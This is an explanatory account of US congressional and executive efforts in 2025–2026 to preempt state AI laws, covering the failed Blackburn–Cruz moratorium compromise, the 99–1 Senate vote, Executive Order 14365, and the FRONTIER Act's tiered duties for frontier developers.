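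Bullock and Arnold acknowledged that other readings were possible, but expected companies to litigate the question whichever reading was correct. They also thought the test could endanger laws that the earlier exemption had protected more securely, such as those on facial recognition and data protection. Blackburn had negotiated to remove any doubt that the ELVIS Act was protected, but the amendment left doubt even on the reading most favorable to her.

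### The objections of 30 June

Critics objected to the burden test within hours. A coalition of more than 130 child safety and consumer protection organizations argued that many recent state laws respond to problems created by algorithms, so they burden AI "by design". EPIC (2025), a privacy group, made the same argument about the ELVIS Act. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) called the new exemptions a "Trojan horse".

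Democrats gathered many of the statements against the compromise in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, complained that the two senators behind the deal had written the language without consulting it. The Songwriters of North America said the provision still favored the technology industry over creators, although Blackburn had made the deal partly on behalf of musicians.

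Unions also objected. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents over 40,000 workers, said the pause would block state laws protecting workers from automation. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, considered the compromise worse than the original in one respect, because it could stop courts from applying long-standing common law to AI companies. The text supports this objection, because common law comes immediately before the burden test, so the test limits it whether or not it also limits the rest of the list.

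Some of Cantwell's examples were weaker. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* warns that the amendment would override state robocall laws, one of which dates from 1981, because they treat automatic dialers differently from human callers. But a machine that only dials numbers does not use AI or issue a score, classification or recommendation, so it probably falls outside the amendment's definitions. Cantwell also warned about thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies. The risk was clearest for suits by states, including one that dozens of attorneys general had brought against Meta, since the platforms' algorithms are central to the alleged harm. It was less clear for suits by families, because the pause restrained only states and their subdivisions. Cantwell and the coalition both said that the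 side relying on a state law would have to prove that the law was not an undue burden, but the amendment contained no rule on who had to prove this.

Conservative opponents had a large audience of their own. Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the conservative Article III Project, took over the first hour of Steve Bannon's *War Room* show on Monday morning to attack the deal. They said technology lobbyists had put a "semi-truck sized" loophole into it. Davis later told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times, but he is the only source for those figures. AP traces the broader hostility to conservatives' belief that social media companies had stifled their speech during the pandemic and around elections. Conservatives who believed this saw little reason to free the same companies from state law, even to help the US compete with China.

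### Blackburn's withdrawal

On Sunday, Blackburn said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). She also dropped her plan to offer an amendment removing the provision. By about two on Monday afternoon, a lobbyist told Nguyen that she might offer one after all. Around six, Bannon announced on his show that she had turned against the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it. Blackburn confirmed her withdrawal at about eight, which IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* puts at less than 24 hours after she made the deal. An hour later she filed an amendment to strike the whole provision, with Cantwell as cosponsor.

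Her statement said that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones, including an online privacy framework and her Kids Online Safety Act. Only the first reason can explain why she changed her mind on Monday, because Congress had not passed those laws on Sunday either, when she still supported the compromise.

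The second reason seems to reflect her general view. She has not opposed all preemption. Her NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, would override future state laws on such copies. It cleared a Senate committee in 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*. The Cruz deal offered preemption without such federal protection.

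Her reasons for deciding that the language was unacceptable are less well documented. On the Senate floor she spoke of "problems with the language" and of concerns among governors, state legislators and attorneys general, but she did not mention the burden test. Her article of 7 July described the provision as a ten-year ban and did not mention the five-year deal.

*Who really won the moratorium fight?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, attributes the reversal largely to LawAI's analysis, which advocacy groups passed to Senate leaders on Monday. It infers that Blackburn backed out once she understood that the exemptions might not work, which fits the timing and her complaint about the language. The newsletter also cites a Politico report that she had accepted the deal partly because she hoped Cruz would advance the Kids Online Safety Act. If so, she may have had a reason to overlook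 flaws in the text on Sunday, but this rests on reporting about her motives, not on her public statements.

Nguyen's article gives most of the credit to Bannon and Davis, citing Republican staffers and lobbyists. Bannon said he called Blackburn on Monday morning, promised his audience's support and told her she didn't have to compromise. He had an obvious interest in claiming the victory, and her spokesperson disputed that he had persuaded her to back out. His early announcement is good evidence that he knew her decision before most people did, but not that he caused it. An official at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, also endorsed Bannon and Davis's account.

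The two explanations are compatible. Davis had told Bannon that the compromise was "actually worse than the original", which was also the AFL-CIO's complaint about the burden test. A drafting flaw gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, and a promise of support from a popular conservative show would have made leaving easier. Public evidence can't establish how much each mattered.

Cruz blamed "outside interests" and listed China, Democratic politicians and left-wing groups among the deal's opponents. Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in the Associated Press article *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the provision. Blackburn had cited those officials' concerns on the floor.

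## The 99–1 vote and later attempts to override state AI laws

The Senate reached the moratorium shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025, during the vote-a-rama. The overnight session appears in the Congressional Record under 30 June. The Republican bill still contained the ten-year pause, as section 40012. Senators had two amendments to the pause before them: the five-year compromise (Amendment 2602) and Blackburn's proposal to strike the section (Amendment 2814).

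### The vote on 1 July

Cruz first called up the compromise on behalf of himself and Blackburn, although she had abandoned it the previous evening. He told the Senate that President Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" and that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted, because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter".

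Blackburn thanked Cruz for his work. She said Congress had not passed an online privacy law or either of two bills on AI and creative work, her NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act, while the states had acted to protect children and performers. She said this proved that the Senate "cannot legislate on emerging technology". That was an exaggeration, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz had sponsored, had become law six weeks earlier. She then asked for a recorded vote.

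Cantwell was the amendment's original cosponsor but did not speak in the debate on it. According to the Congressional Record, two more Democrats, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Andy Kim of New Jersey, and the Alaska Republican Lisa Murkowski also became cosponsors. The amendment consisted of a single instruction, "Strike section 40012", so it removed the new $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure along with the pause.

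The Senate adopted the amendment removing the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against and did not explain his vote during the debate. He is unlikely to have done so out of loyalty to the Republican bill, because he had already opposed it over its cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes.

Later that day the Senate passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Tillis, Rand Paul and Susan Collins of Maine were the three Republicans who voted no. The House accepted the Senate's version, which had no limit on state AI laws, on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

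### What the margin measured

The 99–1 vote greatly overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, as did Cynthia Lummis, who had been likely to back him a few days earlier, and Chuck Grassley, who had leaned toward supporting the pause. By then the compromise was gone and Cruz had asked the Senate to remove the provision. Senators who still liked the idea had little to gain by voting to keep a ten-year version that nobody was defending.

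The vote was counted partly by an accident of procedure. If the Senate had followed Cruz's suggestion, it would have removed the section without recording how each senator voted. A little later in the same session, it adopted an amendment on Medicaid payments by voice vote.

A better measure of the opposition than the 99–1 vote is how many senators would have voted to strike the pause if Cruz had fought for it. The 47 Democrats and independents needed four Republicans to reach 51, because an amendment fails on a tie. Two other amendments won three Republican votes each and failed 50 to 50. One would have put airport rents into aviation safety, and the other would have removed $100 million for the White House budget office.

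Three Republicans had publicly opposed the AI provision before the compromise: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. If they and every Democrat had voted to strike it, the vote would have tied and the pause would have survived. Blackburn's vote would have raised the total to 51, and Murkowski's to 52. By this count, Blackburn's withdrawal from the compromise probably decided the outcome.

The same count casts doubt on Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed "easily." Cantwell and Edward Markey of Massachusetts had filed their own amendment to strip the provision, so Democrats could have forced a vote even if Blackburn had kept to the deal. Cruz would then have needed Murkowski, or one of the three declared opponents, to accept a five-year pause, which was possible but would have left him no votes to spare.

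Cruz needed only 50 senators to defeat Blackburn's amendment, and there were 53 Republicans. His decision not to try suggests that he expected to lose at least four of them. He may also have wanted to spare his colleagues a choice between technology companies and their own governors. Republican leaders had another reason to let the provision go. The whole bill would fail if they lost more than three Republican votes, and they lost exactly three.

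### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in November 2025. House Republican leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, looked for a way to put preemption into the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to vote down. Trump publicly urged Congress to replace 50 state standards with one federal standard, in that bill or a separate one. Using the defense bill avoided the Byrd rule but brought back the 60-vote threshold in the Senate. Republicans needed at least seven Democrats and were offering them little federal regulation in return. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill would not include the provision.

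Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, since preemption has to come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress has given it. The order instead put pressure on states in several ways:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state AI laws it considered onerous.
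- States with laws on that list would become ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.

Non-deployment funds are the part of a state's BEAD grant left over after the state pays for internet connections. New program rules in June 2025 had increased this sum by steering states toward cheaper technologies. NTIA, the agency that runs BEAD, put the savings at about $21 billion, or 42 times the new money in Cruz's provision. The government had already committed these funds to states, so the order put existing broadband money at risk, as Cantwell had feared Cruz's text would.

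The order had a weaker legal basis than Cruz's text. The Supreme Court has held that when Congress attaches conditions to state grants, it must state them clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. The BEAD statute does not mention state AI laws, and the Senate had just voted to remove a section that would have added such a condition. A state could cite that history in court, although the 99–1 vote is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed the statute in 2021. The department's best counterargument is that the statute leaves other uses of BEAD money largely to NTIA's approval. Challenging NTIA in court is also hard, as Weiner had noted, so a state that needed the money soon might have complied.

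### Pairing preemption with federal rules

The order also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except on certain subjects, including child safety and states' own purchases and use of AI. In the resulting framework, published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI but to let them keep their general powers to punish fraud and protect children. This request was narrower than the House ban, which had covered the use of AI as well as its development.

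After their compromise failed, Cruz and Blackburn each proposed separate legislation. Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, which would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations that hinder their AI products but would leave state laws in place. Blackburn released a discussion draft in March 2026 that combined federal preemption with protections she had long sought, including the Kids Online Safety Act and rules on digital copies of performers. Her draft was consistent with her stated reason for leaving the deal, which was that Congress should legislate before it blocks the states.

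In the House, Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a preemption bill, according to LawAI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model. The company had restricted access to it in April 2026 because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The "patchwork" of state laws, which had dominated the argument in 2025, was not her reason. She wanted federal oversight of the most capable models and accepted preemption in exchange for Republican support.

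Their first text was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 with two more Democrats and two more Republicans. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for this provision, according to Allison Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026).

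### The FRONTIER Act

In July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would apply to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

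Representative Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; undergo a yearly independent audit |
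| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a federally licensed outside body to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger.

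In exchange, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their laws protecting minors, their rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, and control over their own procurement.

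This is a much smaller override than the one the Senate struck. The ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had struggled to protect in 2025, would very likely survive, because it bars copying singers' voices and doesn't address audits or catastrophic risk. State attorneys general, who would have lost enforcement powers under the moratorium, could opt in to receive companies' reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

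Two points in the summary are less favorable to states. It mentions no end date for the override, whereas the override in the June draft would have lapsed after three years. It also leaves the meaning of "new" obligations unclear. If the word covers only laws passed after the federal one, existing laws like SB 53 would survive, but the summary presents those laws as the target. Companies and states would probably litigate the question unless the bill's wording settled it.

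Obernolte still argued for a single standard. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by his office, he said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", and the Democrat Scott Peters contrasted it with "a fifty-state patchwork". Unlike in 2025, the federal rules and the override of state laws would arrive together. Under Obernolte's earlier proposal, states would have had to stop regulating AI first and trust Congress to follow with federal rules.

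The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, had objected to the June draft's preemption but now backs the bill, according to Representative Trahan's office. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading opponent of the 2025 ban, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still preempt state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

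A proposal in November 2026 would set federal rules as a minimum, as many consumer and environmental laws do, and let stricter state laws stand. This would answer ARI's objection about state safeguards, but Republicans and developers would lose most of what they stood to gain, because companies would again have to follow the strictest state's rules on audits and reporting.

### Congress after the midterms

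Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

New attempts to override state AI laws will face a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in the November midterms (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that the party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, after victories in states including Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. With 56, Democrats would still need four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. Republicans who want to override state laws have lost the option of using a reconciliation bill, as they did in 2025,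 because the majority party controls whether the Senate takes one up and what goes into it.

AI became an issue in the contest to lead the new majority. Hickenlooper (2026) asked both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan they could start on their first day. He wanted independent evaluation of AI models, clear rules for holding companies accountable and possibly a select committee on AI. His letter does not mention state laws. Giella reports that Van Hollen replied by promising mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Mandatory evaluation overlaps with the FRONTIER Act's central requirement. Democrats may therefore be able to write similar federal rules without offering preemption in return, but they would need some Republican votes to pass them, and Republicans are likely to ask for preemption.
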